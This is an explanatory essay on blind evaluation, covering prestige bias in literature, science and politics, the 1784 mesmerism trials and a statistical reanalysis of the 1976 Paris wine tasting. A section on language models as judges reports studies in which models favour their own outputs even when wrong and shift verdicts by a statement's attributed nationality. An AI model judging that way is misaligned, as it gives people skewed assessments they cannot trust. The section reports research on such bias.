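# Blind Evaluation: Separating Judgment from Reputation and Source

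## What is blind evaluation, and what is it meant to achieve?

Blind evaluation means judging something without knowing who or what produced it. Wine tasters drink without seeing the labels, as a panel did at a well-known Paris tasting in 1976, and orchestras audition musicians who play behind a screen. Many academic journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before reviewers read them. People set up these procedures because they suspect that knowing the source would change the verdict, and they think it should not.

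In the early 1980s, the novelist Doris Lessing tried the idea on her own profession. She wrote *The Diary of a Good Neighbour* under the name Jane Somers, and it went out to publishers as the work of a beginner. Jonathan Cape, her British publisher, turned it down. Lessing wrote two novels as Somers, and Cape called one of them "not commercially viable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doris Lessing remembered* (2013). Michael Joseph published the *Diary* in 1983, and The Spectator's *Alias Doris* put its sales at 2,000 hardbacks, at a time when any novel under Lessing's name might sell half a million.

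Doris Lessing's submission of a book under the pen name Jane Somers was a weak experiment. Sources disagree on how often the book was refused. The London Review of Books reported two refusals out of three submissions, while The Spectator reported ten refusals. The National Library of Scotland's *Doris Lessing's pen name 'Jane Somers'* records that the firms that published the book, Michael Joseph and the American house Knopf, knew from the beginning that Lessing had written it and gave it little publicity, so low sales may reflect thin advertising as much as readers' opinions. Also, no editor at Cape first read the same typescript with Lessing's name on it, so Cape might have disliked the book even if its editors had known she wrote it.

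Blinding means withholding information about a source from the people who judge its work. A source cue is any sign of who or what produced the work: a name, an institution, a price, an "AI-generated" label. The usual worry about source cues is prestige bias, which means giving a high-status source more credit than its status warrants as evidence. A publisher can reasonably expect a Lessing novel to sell, because her novels have sold. The publisher shows prestige bias only by giving the book more credit for her name than that record supports.

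Academic journals use the term single-blind review when the reviewers know who the authors are but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. A few journals also keep the authors' names from the editors.

Which cues to hide depends on what the judge has to decide. In *No Peeking*, a defence of blind review in science, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) define blinding as masking task-irrelevant information, meaning information that is not good evidence for answering the judge's question. On the television show *The Voice*, the judges face away from the singers because they are judging how well each person sings. A fingerprint examiner does not need to hear about the defendant's alibi, though a jury does. The same fact can also be irrelevant at one stage of a review and relevant at another. Some journals ask reviewers to assess a study's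 methods before showing them the results, so that dislike of a finding cannot bias their assessment of the methods.

Ballantyne and Celniker credit blinding with making evaluation more impartial, in the sense of treating like cases alike, and more credible to outsiders. They note that a perfectly impartial reviewer can still praise a bad paper. Their argument for credibility is weaker, and they offer it as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that people have less trust in institutions they perceive as biased, but this does not test blind review itself.

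### From mesmerism to the sociology journals

One of the earliest well-documented uses of blinding was in a test of a medical treatment. Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who had moved from Vienna to Paris, taught that an invisible fluid called animal magnetism ran through all living bodies and that he could cure disease by directing it. In 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission to investigate these claims, with Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier among its members. Mesmer refused to let anyone examine his methods, so the commissioners worked with his follower Deslon.

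The commissioners decided early on not to count cures, since many sick people recover without treatment. Instead, they tried to separate the effects of the fluid from those of the patient's belief in it. Their documents, translated into English in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014), describe the trials. Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden. A blindfolded boy of about twelve, whom Deslon had chosen for his sensitivity, was then led to four untreated trees, each farther from the apricot than the last. He sweated and coughed at the first, grew more confused at the next two, and lost consciousness at the fourth, 48 feet from the apricot. In another trial, a woman had convulsions at the fourth of a series of ordinary porcelain cups, then drank calmly from the one cup Deslon had magnetised.

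So belief without the fluid was enough to produce the effects. To find out whether the fluid did anything without belief, the commissioners replaced the door between two rooms with a paper screen and seated a linen worker beside it on the pretext of giving her some sewing. Magnetism was supposed to pass through paper. A commissioner magnetised her through the screen for half an hour, following all the rules, while she chatted cheerfully and said she felt well. Earlier, when she only believed that someone was magnetising her, she had fallen into a fit within three minutes. Most later blind tests follow the same logic, varying first what people believe and then the thing being tested, while holding the other constant.

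Doctors were slow to apply blind evaluation to their own treatments. *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* (Kaptchuk, 2011) traces masked tests back to the exorcisms of the late sixteenth century. In medicine, according to Kaptchuk, blind tests were used mainly in disputes with unconventional healers from the 1784 commission until near the end of the nineteenth century. In 1800 the English physician John Haygarth showed that fake wooden rods relieved rheumatism about as well as the metal "tractors" then sold for the purpose. In an 1879–80 trial of a homeopathic remedy in Milwaukee, neither the patients nor the experimenters knew who was getting sugar pills. Mainstream treatments were tested this way later. Between 1911 and 1914 the German physician Adolf Bingel gave 937 patients, in alternation, either diphtheria antitoxin or plain horse serum, and only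 he knew which patient had received which. Even so, Kaptchuk writes, blind assessment remained marginal in medical research until doctors accepted random assignment in the second half of the twentieth century.

Journals adopted blind evaluation later still, hiding the author's identity. In June 1955 the *American Sociological Review* announced that, as an experiment, its assistant editors would judge all papers "without name or institutional identification". *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation* (Pontille and Torny, 2015) reprints the notice. Contributors were to put their names on a separate cover page, which the office could detach. By 1967 the American Sociological Association had extended the rule to all its journals. That same year the sociologist Lowry objected in print that readers learn from a name about a writer's training, previous work and likely biases, which helps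 them judge how far to rely on the writer's claims. Most editors in physics, medicine and biology took a similar view. They trusted an experiment partly because of the laboratory's earlier results, and they expected reviewers to guess at the author anyway.

The sociologists had wanted editors to judge a paper's content and ignore its author's reputation. When anonymity spread to other fields in the 1970s, the push came in part from groups demanding equal treatment, according to Horbach and Halffman's *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (2018). Women in the American learned societies were the most prominent of these groups and could point to low acceptance rates for women's papers. A procedure might achieve one of these goals but not the other. The labels "single blind" and "double blind" came into common use only in the mid-1980s, when journals took them over from clinical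 trials.

### What blinding leaves in place

A verdict can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with names. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a score out of ten. A simple way to picture the score is as a sum:

score = Q + S + B + E

Q is the quality the reviewer is supposed to measure, and S is the shift that a source cue causes. B is the shift from every other systematic cause, such as loyalty to a rival theory or impatience with a topic. E is noise, the random variation that would differ if the same reviewer read the same paper on another day. Noise scatters scores rather than pushing them in a consistent direction, as bias does.

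Blinding, if it works, sets S to zero, but it does not affect B. For example, Ballantyne and Celniker imagine an old-school reviewer who is annoyed by new statistical methods. The reviewer has to assess those methods, so they can't be hidden, and the annoyance remains. Blinding does not affect E either. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, list four topics in the research on bias in peer review: errors in assessing true quality, the social characteristics of the reviewer, the content of the submission, and the social characteristics of the author. Removing the author's name directly addresses only the last of these.

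Removing one bias can make a score less accurate. Suppose a paper deserves a 6, but the reviewer adds a point for the famous university and takes off two for the unfashionable method, giving it a 5. If the university is hidden, the score drops to 4. The blind score is more impartial but less accurate, because the two errors had partly cancelled each other. There is no way to know in general how often this happens. Over many papers, blinding should still help because it removes a source of error that favours some authors over others, but it doesn't guarantee a better verdict on any single paper.

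The way to reduce noise is instead to collect more judgments. If nine reviewers score a paper independently, the typical random error in their average is a third of one reviewer's, but averaging does not reduce any bias they all share.

Researchers who study judgment call these two kinds of failure low reliability and low validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same thing agree, and validity is how far judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. Two reviewers who accept everything from a certain laboratory will agree perfectly about its papers, so their verdicts are reliable, but they may have no validity. Low reliability, however, limits validity, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely. In the standard theory of psychological tests, where errors are random, the correlation between a score and true quality cannot exceed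 the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 allows a correlation of at most 0.5.

### Testing a judging procedure without an answer key

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare their verdicts with independent right answers, known as ground truth. There is usually no ground truth for the quality of a novel or the rightness of an act, but researchers can still learn a fair amount indirectly.

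One way to test whether a source affects judgment is to show the same content under different source labels, either to different judges or to the same judge at different times, and compare the ratings. Experimenters have done this with a manuscript that carried a Nobel laureate's name for only some reviewers. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used the method on a far larger scale, with four language models as judges. The models made 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on social, political and public-health topics. Some statements carried no source, while others were attributed to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. When no source was given, the models agreed closely with one another, and each was consistent across its own assessments. Attributing a statement to a Chinese individual lowered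 the agreement scores of all four models, with the largest drop in Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese system.

Since the words were the same, the attribution must have caused the drop. The strength of a label swap is that it isolates the label's effect, which is why the commissioners of 1784 learned so much from untreated trees. But the method cannot show which of the two ratings is better. It also cannot show, without further argument, whether the judges were prejudiced or were making reasonable use of what they knew about the source. An average shift of zero does not fully rule out bias, because some judges may have marked a famous name up while others marked it down. A label swap also cannot detect biases unrelated to the label.

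Experimenters can test for noise by having several judges rate the same item independently, or by having one judge rate it again later, and measuring how well the ratings match. Seeber and Bacchelli list low agreement between reviewers among the documented weaknesses of peer review. Some of that disagreement is probably not strictly noise, since one reviewer may care about originality and another about technical soundness, and each might give the same verdict again a month later. Only repeat ratings by the same judge can separate noise from these consistent differences, but human judges tend to remember what they have already read.

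Good agreement proves little about validity. The four language models may have agreed closely in the blind condition because they all detected something real in the statements, or equally because they had learned the same habits from similar training text. Repeating the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

A third option is to compare the verdicts with later performance. Pleskac and colleagues (2023), whose study Ballantyne and Celniker describe, did this with talks and posters submitted to a conference on judgment and decision making. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured submissions with senior coauthors and marked down Asian authors, while reviewers who could not see the names showed neither tendency. The reviewers who saw the names were no better at predicting expert ratings of quality, attendance at the talks or eventual publication.

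This comes closest to a test of validity, but the outcomes are only proxies for quality. People go to hear a speaker because the speaker is famous, and a well-known author may find it easier to publish. Here that flaw arguably strengthens the result. If reputation affects attendance and publication, reviewers who knew the names should have predicted both better, but no such advantage appeared. In other settings, the flaw would make prestige bias look like foresight. Selection is also a problem. A rejected talk never draws an audience, so a committee learns much less about the talks it wrongly rejected than about those it wrongly accepted.

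The method also needs a later event that bears on the quality being judged, such as a wine aging well or badly, or other scientists failing to replicate a finding. It is hard to name a comparable event for a moral judgment. Label swaps and repeated ratings can still be used on moral judgments, but they cannot establish that a judgment is correct.

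## Does a famous name change how the same words are judged?

In the early 1930s, psychologists were swapping the names on literature and political statements. They expected readers to think better of a text that carried a name they respected, and called this effect prestige suggestion.

Sherif (1935) ran the best-known literary test of this question in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*. Students ranked sixteen authors, including Dickens, Tolstoy and Mark Twain, by how much they liked each one's writing. A month later they ranked sixteen descriptive passages of three or four lines each. Each passage had a different author's name from the list under it, but Robert Louis Stevenson had written them all, and three judges had found them about equal in literary value. Sherif then calculated the correlation between the two rankings for each student. If the names had no influence, the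 average correlation should have been close to zero.

He ran the experiment three times, on 228 people in all. The second run, in Ankara, used the names of twelve Turkish authors and twelve passages by a single writer. Afterwards he asked readers whether they had made a special effort to keep the names from influencing them.

| Group | Average correlation, readers who made no special effort | Average correlation, readers who ignored the names |
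|---|---|---|
| Harvard, first run | +0.45 (25 readers) | −0.30 (8 readers) |
| Radcliffe, first run | +0.53 (11) | +0.04 (8) |
| Ankara, men | +0.46 (67) | left out |
| Ankara, women | +0.50 (39) | left out |
| Harvard, second run | +0.33 (32) | −0.03 (9, all three second-run groups together) |
| Radcliffe, second run | +0.45 (17) | |
| Other adults, second run | +0.30 (18) | |

In every group, readers who made no effort to resist the names tended to prefer the passages labelled with their favourite authors. A correlation of 0.45 means that one ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The prestige of the names also varied. One reader had ranked Twain second among the authors but put the "Twain" passage last, and blamed a recent critical study of Twain's writings.

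In the first run each passage always carried the same name, so Stevenson's better passages might have landed under the better-liked names by chance. Sherif's reply was that readers who ignored the names showed practically no correlation. But −0.30 is not practically zero. Perhaps the passages under the favoured names were slightly worse, or perhaps those eight readers overcorrected. The later runs answer the worry better, because Sherif printed the passages in two versions with the names redistributed, and the correlations stayed positive. (The group sizes he gives for the last run add up to more than the 70 people he says took part, so its figures need some caution.)

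Sherif's study also doesn't show that readers can disregard a name just by deciding to. Sherif grouped readers who physically covered the names with those who only tried not to think about them. Everyone in this group had chosen to resist the names, so they may have differed from the other readers to begin with.

The correlations are a poor guide to how large the effect was, because Sherif deliberately made the passages about equal in quality. A reader who must rank sixteen nearly equal passages will sort them by whatever else differs, so even a tiny preference for a name can decide the order. The same preference might have changed nothing if half the passages had been plainly bad.

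Irving Lorge and C. C. Curtiss published the best-known political version in 1936. Their subjects rated 50 quotations on a five-point scale of agreement. Each quotation had two names under it, and the subjects guessed which person had written it. About a month later they rated the quotations again, with only one name under each. Lorge had also asked how much they respected each person's political opinions, and he found that ratings tended to rise when the name was a respected one.

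A famous example uses Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, summarise the result as more agreement when the remark is attributed to Jefferson than when it is attributed to Lenin. Popular accounts have turned this difference in average agreement into a much stronger claim. In Psych Web's *Persuasion and Attitude Change*, students agree with the remark when it is attributed to Jefferson and disagree when it is attributed to Lenin.

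### Asch's objection: a different sentence

Lorge concluded that people had changed their evaluation of an unchanged object, and that logical subjects would have given the same rating both times. Solomon Asch disagreed. He had suggested in 1940 that social influence works through "a change in the object of judgment", a phrase that *Understanding the Influence of Others* (Smith, 2003) takes as its starting point. In 1948 Asch developed this into an attack on the idea of prestige suggestion. "A little rebellion" suggests healthy agitation within a republic when it comes from Jefferson, but revolution when it comes from Lenin. Someone who approves of agitation and disapproves of revolution can rate the two differently without being inconsistent.

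The disagreement can be put as two formulas:

Lorge: rating = value of the text + shift caused by the name

Asch: rating = value of what the reader takes the text to mean, given the name

Lorge's view implies that any two equally respected names should have the same effect on any text, while Asch's view is that the effect depends on how the name fits the words.

Asch asked two groups of students to explain the same passage, which argued that the old capitalism of low wages and resistance to collective bargaining had gone for good. One group saw it attributed to Harry Bridges, a well-known union leader, and the other to Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce. Students who thought Bridges had written the passage took it as an account of what labour had won against the employers, and of its resolve to defend those gains. Students who thought Johnston had written it took it as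 advice on what policy would best serve enlightened business, a reading the wording also allows.

Removing the name removes an error if Lorge was right, but if Asch was right, it also removes information that readers need to understand the sentence. Without the name, they will probably guess what sort of person would write such a thing, so in a blind rating they may judge a meaning the author did not intend.

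The students' explanations are good evidence that the interpretation changes with the name, but weaker evidence that the interpretation comes before the judgment. A student who dislikes union leaders might dislike the passage as soon as he sees Bridges's name, and then describe it in terms that justify the dislike. Asch's account also fits Sherif's experiment poorly, since it is hard to see how the meaning of three lines of description could change much between Dickens and Hardy. For that experiment, Asch suggested instead that students who could barely tell the passages apart would assume the task had a sensible answer and use the only obvious difference, the name, to work out which passages they were expected to like. That is plausible, but it would mean that a name can change a rating without changing the meaning.

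### How to separate bias from a change of meaning

A clean experiment would fix the meaning and vary the name. Some readers of the Jefferson sentence would get a note explaining that "rebellion" means armed overthrow of the government, and others a note explaining that it means noisy but lawful protest. Half of each group would see Jefferson's name and half Lenin's. If Asch was right, the note should change the ratings a great deal and the name should have little further effect. If Lorge was right, the ratings under the two names should still differ in both groups.

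Researchers have carried out parts of this design. In three experiments described by Smith, Allen and Wilder in 1980 gave people sentences such as one about never going "out of my way" to help somebody. Participants marked what they thought the phrase meant on a ten-point scale from being inconvenienced to risking one's life. Learning how other people had understood the phrase changed their interpretation, which affected whether they agreed with the whole sentence. So a social cue can change agreement by changing meaning, as Asch supposed. But the cue here was other readers' interpretations, and a famous author's name may work differently.

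Smith's own experiments had mixed results. Students read opinions of a newspaper article, supposedly from ten earlier readers, then judged the article's slant themselves. Smith expected the opinions to change how the students interpreted the article, and that interpretation to change their attitudes. The results fitted this model for articles that opposed a proposal, but not for articles that supported one. In a final experiment, the opinions had more influence when the wording was ambiguous and none when it was clearer. That favours Asch, since a name can't change the meaning of a sentence that has only one possible meaning. But ambiguous writing is also harder to evaluate, and people may rely on any available cue when a judgment is hard.

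We can also separate the two accounts by looking at what happens when people forget the source. If the name only raises or lowers the rating, its effect should fade as readers forget it, whereas a changed understanding of the text could remain. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave readers identical texts attributed to trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. According to Psych Web, the sources made a big difference at first, but a month later the difference had gone and people could no longer name the source. This fading effect looks like Lorge's removable shift.

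Later research complicates this. Psych Web reports that a distrusted message reliably regained its influence over time (the sleeper effect) only when people learned after reading it, rather than before, that the source was unreliable. Both accounts may be right at different moments. A name seen first might affect how people understand the text, while one seen afterwards might only make them discount it for a while. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust a source from the start don't read very carefully.

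Translation is a harder case for Asch, because the original limits what the translation is supposed to mean. In *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* (2026), an experiment with English and Chinese, translations carried a senior professional's label, a peer's label, or no name. Compared with anonymous translations, the professional label raised quality ratings by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45), and the peer label lowered them by 0.22. Without the anonymous baseline, the bonus and the penalty would have appeared as a single difference between the two labels.

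Some of this could still come from readers interpreting the words differently. An unusual word may look like a deliberate choice in a professional's work and a mistake in a student's. But I think it is hard to explain all the results this way.

 Asch's account is strongest for short political statements, where one word can stand for very different programmes, and weakest for descriptive prose.

### How large is the effect, and when does it disappear?

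Klein and colleagues repeated the quotation experiment in 2013 as part of the Many Labs project, which tested thirteen psychological effects in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The 6,344 participants were about 26 years old on average (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Data from investigating variation in replicability*). This time the quotation was a vow to live free even if it meant death, attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden.

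People agreed with the quotation more under Washington's name than under Osama bin Laden's, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who saw Washington's name would agree more strongly about 58% of the time, against 50% if the name made no difference. The effect was among the ten that replicated consistently, but it is modest for a contrast between a national hero and the man behind the September 11 attacks. The experiment also doesn't settle Asch's question, since living free could mean national independence to one reader and holy war to another.

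Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, looked for a similar effect and did not find one. They collected 60 little-known quotations on love, friendship, money, success, science and literature. In one experiment, 161 people chose between pairs of quotations, one with a famous man's name and the other with an invented name. Fame made no significant difference in any group of topics. The preferences of a separate group, who saw the same quotations without names, did predict which quotations people chose.

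In another experiment, 190 people rated the same six quotations. For each quotation, half the readers saw a famous name and the rest saw an unknown one. Ratings were somewhat higher under the famous names, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 95 people in each group, a single test would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations only a little more than half the time, so one null result would be weak evidence against an effect of that size. The six results together are stronger evidence, because if every quotation had a true effect that large and the tests were independent, all six would miss it only about once in a hundred tries. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

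The choice of names probably explains much of the difference from Many Labs. Acerbi and Tehrani removed controversial political figures, including Lenin, from their list of celebrities. They compared famous names with unknown ones, whereas Many Labs compared a hero with an enemy. An unknown name gives readers no reason to dislike a sentence. Sherif's results fit this explanation too. All his American authors were well known, and how much each reader liked them predicted the rankings.

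Acerbi and Tehrani suggest another reason, that people don't need expert help to decide whether they like a quotation about friendship. They also question the common assumption that sayings spread because people credit them to Einstein. One remark credited to him, that insanity is doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results, appeared in a Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet in 1981, some 25 years after his death. A good line may spread first and be credited to someone famous later, as people forget who said it and supply a name they know.

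How much a source sways readers also depends on how involved they are. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message containing either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the communicator's likability had no effect on them. Likability did sway students who expected to discuss a different topic. A conscientious reviewer is more like the first group, so experiments on people with nothing at stake may overstate how much names influence professional judges, though a tired reviewer with many submissions to read may be closer to the second group.

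### Richards's unsigned poems

In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards gave a reason to doubt that people judge better without names, even if names distort judgment. He gave his audiences at Cambridge, mostly undergraduates studying English, poems without the poets' names and asked for written comments. They had about a week to read each set. The book analyses their responses to thirteen poems.

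When the poets' names were removed, many readers disliked a sonnet by John Donne and a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins, while verse by the popular army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy did better. Without a name to mark a poem as important, readers fell back on stock responses, private memories and fixed ideas about what poetry should sound like. Removing the names revealed habits that readers already had.

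Using the rankings as evidence of bad judgment is partly circular, because Donne's reputation is part of the reason for thinking him better than Studdert Kennedy. The stronger evidence is that many readers failed to work out the plain sense of the poems, which is a mistake whoever wrote them. But Richards had no comparison group that saw the names, so he could not tell whether readers who saw them would have understood the poems better or only known which ones to praise.

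### Language models as judges

Developers now use language models to grade other models' output, so it matters whether models respond to names too. Germani and Spitale found that models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a Chinese person, which suggests that they do. Most models in the study also agreed slightly less with a statement when told that another AI had written it.

Some of the largest drops concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, where Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by as much as 75%, apparently because the statement differed from the view the model associated with a Chinese person. This resembles Asch's effect in one respect, because the model may have been rating how well the statement matched its supposed author instead of whether the statement was right. Researchers could easily run the experiment with explanatory notes on models, because each rating can start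 in a fresh session.

The text can also signal authority. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues added made-up references to answers and found that the references could sway model judges, which removing the author's name would not have prevented.

It also wouldn't prevent self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models scored their own summaries higher than summaries by others, even when human readers considered them equally good. Training a model to better recognise its own writing also strengthened the preference. In 2025 Laurito and colleagues found a broader version, which they called AI–AI bias. When models chose between products, academic papers and films using descriptions written by people or by AI, they picked the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges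 did.

A preference for AI writing isn't necessarily a bias, since the writing might be better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with mathematics, factual and programming questions that had known answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were more often correct. But the models also tended to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong, though less so when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the size of the effect may have changed.

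An explicit AI label and an AI writing style can push a model's verdict in opposite directions. The label slightly lowered agreement in Germani and Spitale's study, while Laurito and colleagues found a preference for unlabeled AI-written text. Hiding the label doesn't remove the influence of style. That would require rewriting the text, which might change the quality the judge is supposed to assess.

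## What did the 1976 Paris wine tasting show?

Asch argued that a name can change what a sentence means to its reader. Wine has no sentence to reinterpret, so it offers a simpler test of how judges respond when the label is hidden. The best-known such test took place in Paris on 24 May 1976. Steven Spurrier, an English wine merchant in the city, and his colleague Patricia Gallagher invited nine French experts to taste French and Californian wines without knowing which was which. The panel included Odette Kahn, editor of the *Revue du Vin de France*, and Aubert de Villaine, a director of the Domaine de la Romanée-Conti in Burgundy.

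The judges tasted a set of white wines and a set of red wines, each with six from California and four from France. The whites were Californian Chardonnays and white Burgundies, and the reds were Californian Cabernet Sauvignons and red Bordeaux. Each judge scored every wine from 0 to 20, and Spurrier added up the scores. Wines from California's Napa Valley came first in both sets, the 1973 Chateau Montelena among the whites and the 1973 Stag's Leap Wine Cellars among the reds.

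According to Taber's *Judgment of Paris*, the organisers hid the labels because they worried that French judges would favour wines they knew to be French. Californian whites had beaten French ones in New York about six months earlier, but defenders of the French wines blamed biased American tasters and damage during shipping. In Paris, where the judges were French and the Californian wines had come from overseas, both problems should have counted against California.

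Spurrier and Gallagher also scored the wines but left their own scores out of the official result. A Californian newsletter later printed totals that included them, and many researchers have since used all eleven sets of scores. De Nicoló (2024) points out this mistake in *Wine ratings and commercial reality*, and it matters a good deal.

### First place among the reds

Stag's Leap came first on the official count with 127.5 points out of 180, followed by Château Mouton-Rothschild with 126, Château Haut-Brion with 125.5 and Château Montrose with 122. The next wine, Ridge Monte Bello from California, was far behind with 103.5. If the sommelier Christian Vanneque had given Stag's Leap 15 points instead of 16.5, it would have tied with Mouton.

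Adding up raw scores gives more influence to judges who use a wider range of scores. Kahn's scores for the reds ran from 2 to 15, while those of another judge, Pierre Tari, ran from 11 to 17, so her preferences affected the totals more than his. In *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically* (1999), the Princeton economists Ashenfelter and Quandt dealt with this by replacing each judge's scores with ranks, from 1 for the favourite to 10 for the least liked, and adding up the ranks. Taber reports that Stag's Leap still came first in their analysis, followed by Montrose, Mouton and Haut-Brion. Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2020), in *Wine Ratings*, also used ranks and found a tie between Stag's Leap and Montrose. Both analyses included the organisers' scores.

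Domenic Cicchetti objected in 2004 that converting the scores to ranks makes the results invalid. Ranks do lose information. Kahn gave her second-favourite red 13 points, all four French wines 12, and the next wine 7. With tied wines sharing the average of their places, these scores become ranks of 2, 4.5 and 7, so a one-point gap and a five-point gap both become 2.5 ranks. But raw scores have a problem too, because five of Kahn's points may not have meant as much as five of Tari's.

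Another method is the Borda count, from voting theory. *Wine rankings and the Borda method* (Barberà, Bossert and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) defines it by comparing pairs of wines. For each judge, a wine receives the number of wines it beats minus the number that beat it, and its Borda count is the sum across judges. When every judge has scored every wine, this produces the same order as adding up ranks. Yet the Borda count of the official scores puts Haut-Brion first, while Ashenfelter and Quandt's analysis put it fourth.

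The difference comes from the organisers' scores. Gallagher gave Haut-Brion 12 points, placing it ninth on her card, and Spurrier gave it 8, placing it last on his. With only the nine official judges, Haut-Brion's ranks add up to 30, compared with 32.5 for both Stag's Leap and Montrose and 36.5 for Mouton. With the organisers included, its total rises to 49 and it drops to fourth.

Laraki and Balinski (2012), in *How Best to Rank Wines*, argue for a third method, majority judgment. It ranks each wine by its median score, the middle score when they are put in order, so a single very high or very low score has little effect. If wines tie, the method removes one median score from each and compares the medians again, repeating this until the tie is broken. The four leading reds all had a median of 14 from the official judges. After the first removal, Haut-Brion falls to 13.5 and Montrose to 12.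 Stag's Leap and Mouton stay level for another round, and then Stag's Leap wins by 14 to 12. De Nicoló reports that majority judgment put a French wine first, but this happens only when the organisers' scores are included.

| Method | Winner, nine official judges | Winner, organisers included |
|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | Stag's Leap | Stag's Leap |
| Adding ranks, or the Borda count | Haut-Brion | Stag's Leap and Montrose tie |
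| Majority judgment | Stag's Leap | Mouton |

Each of the four leading wines can finish first or tie for first, depending on the ranking method, because the wines were so close. Five of the nine judges preferred Haut-Brion to Stag's Leap, three preferred Stag's Leap, and one scored them equally. Montrose beat Stag's Leap by the same split. Stag's Leap won on points because the judges who preferred it tended to prefer it by wider margins.

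### How large a lead would have meant something?

De Nicoló used only the nine official judges' scores and began by standardising them. He measured how far each score lay from that judge's average, in units of that judge's spread, and then converted the results back to roughly the original scale. This gives Kahn and Tari equal influence and, unlike ranking, keeps the size of the gaps between scores.

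On this scale Stag's Leap averaged 13.98 and Mouton 13.94. De Nicoló then calculated the least significant difference, the smallest gap between two averages that would count as statistically significant. If two wines were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in twenty. For the reds it was about 2.6 points, while the gap between Stag's Leap and Mouton was 0.04.

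*Analysis of a Wine Tasting* (Lindley, 2006) reached much the same view using a Bayesian analysis, which combines the scores with prior assumptions about how much wines and tasters vary. Lindley found that even skilled tasters can often be out by as much as 3 points on the 20-point scale. If errors of that size are typical and independent, the average of nine judges will be out by about 1 point, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.4. Stag's Leap's average raw score was 0.17 points higher than Mouton's. Taber says Lindley considered the two wines level.

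The French reds scored higher as a group than the Californian reds. The four French wines averaged 13.13 on De Nicoló's scale, and the six Californian wines averaged 10.93. Lindley, who included the organisers' scores, also found a French lead of about 2 points. Of the Californian reds, only Stag's Leap and, less clearly, Ridge could compete with the Bordeaux.

The evidence for California was stronger in the whites, although the newspapers wrote more about the reds. Montelena averaged 15.29 on the standardised scale, Meursault Charmes from Burgundy 14.64, and Chalone from California 13.57. The other three French whites scored between 10.06 and 11.78. A difference had to be about 2.4 points to be statistically significant, so Montelena was clearly ahead of those three, and Chalone of two of them. For each of the four French whites, at least seven of the nine judges gave Montelena a higher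 score.

There are reasons for caution about the whites too. Ten wines make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still pass De Nicoló's test by chance. Records of the scores also differ. In the version De Nicoló uses, Montelena and the Meursault tie at 130.5 raw points, but other sources give the Meursault 126.5. The two countries' whites averaged about the same, 11.03 for California and 11.84 for France, though one very unpopular Californian wine, from David Bruce, pulled California's average down.

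Wine Gourd's *The Judgment of Paris demonstrated nothing, statistically speaking* (2020) compares the two countries rather than the particular bottles. Its analysis covers all twenty wines and all eleven scorers, and treats the wines as a sample from the many that Spurrier might have chosen. If country made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 26% of the time, which is too often to conclude that one country's wines were better. Combining the reds and whites also hides the fact that the French lead was in the reds. The "nothing" in the title is too strong, since the same analysis found clear differences between individual wines.

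### How far did the judges agree?

Quandt (2006), in *Measurement and Inference in Wine Tasting*, recommends a measure of agreement called Kendall's W. To calculate it, rank the wines for each judge and add up each wine's ranks. If the judges agree, some wines will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals will bunch together. The formula is

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

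where m is the number of judges, n is the number of wines, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each wine's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the judges give the same ranking and 0 when every wine has the same total. Nine judges ranking wines at random would get a W of about 0.11 on average.

For the white wines, W was 0.43 with the organisers included and about 0.50 for the official nine judges. Much of this agreement came from the David Bruce Chardonnay, which all nine put last. Without it, W falls to about 0.31, roughly the same as for all ten reds. With nine judges, a W of that size means that the average correlation between two judges' rankings was only a little over 0.2.

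Gergaud and colleagues note that Vanneque gave Clos du Val, a Californian red, 16.5, while de Villaine gave it 5 and Kahn 2. *Assessing the Reliability of Blind Wine Tasting* (2012) measures agreement among the judges separately for each of the ten whites and rates it as poor for four, and worst for the French Clos des Mouches.

The panel's verdict was still more dependable than any single judge's. With an average correlation of 0.22 between judges, the standard formula gives the nine judges' combined ranking a reliability of about 0.7. A second panel of similar judges would probably produce a broadly similar ranking, again separating the top four reds from most of the others, but it could easily put those four in a different order.

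Cicchetti (2006), in *The Paris 1976 Wine Tastings Revisited Once More*, classed five of the eleven tasters as consistent and six as inconsistent, and found that the two groups gave quite different results. But no taster scored the same wine twice in a flight, so one with unusual but stable preferences could look inconsistent simply by disagreeing with the rest.

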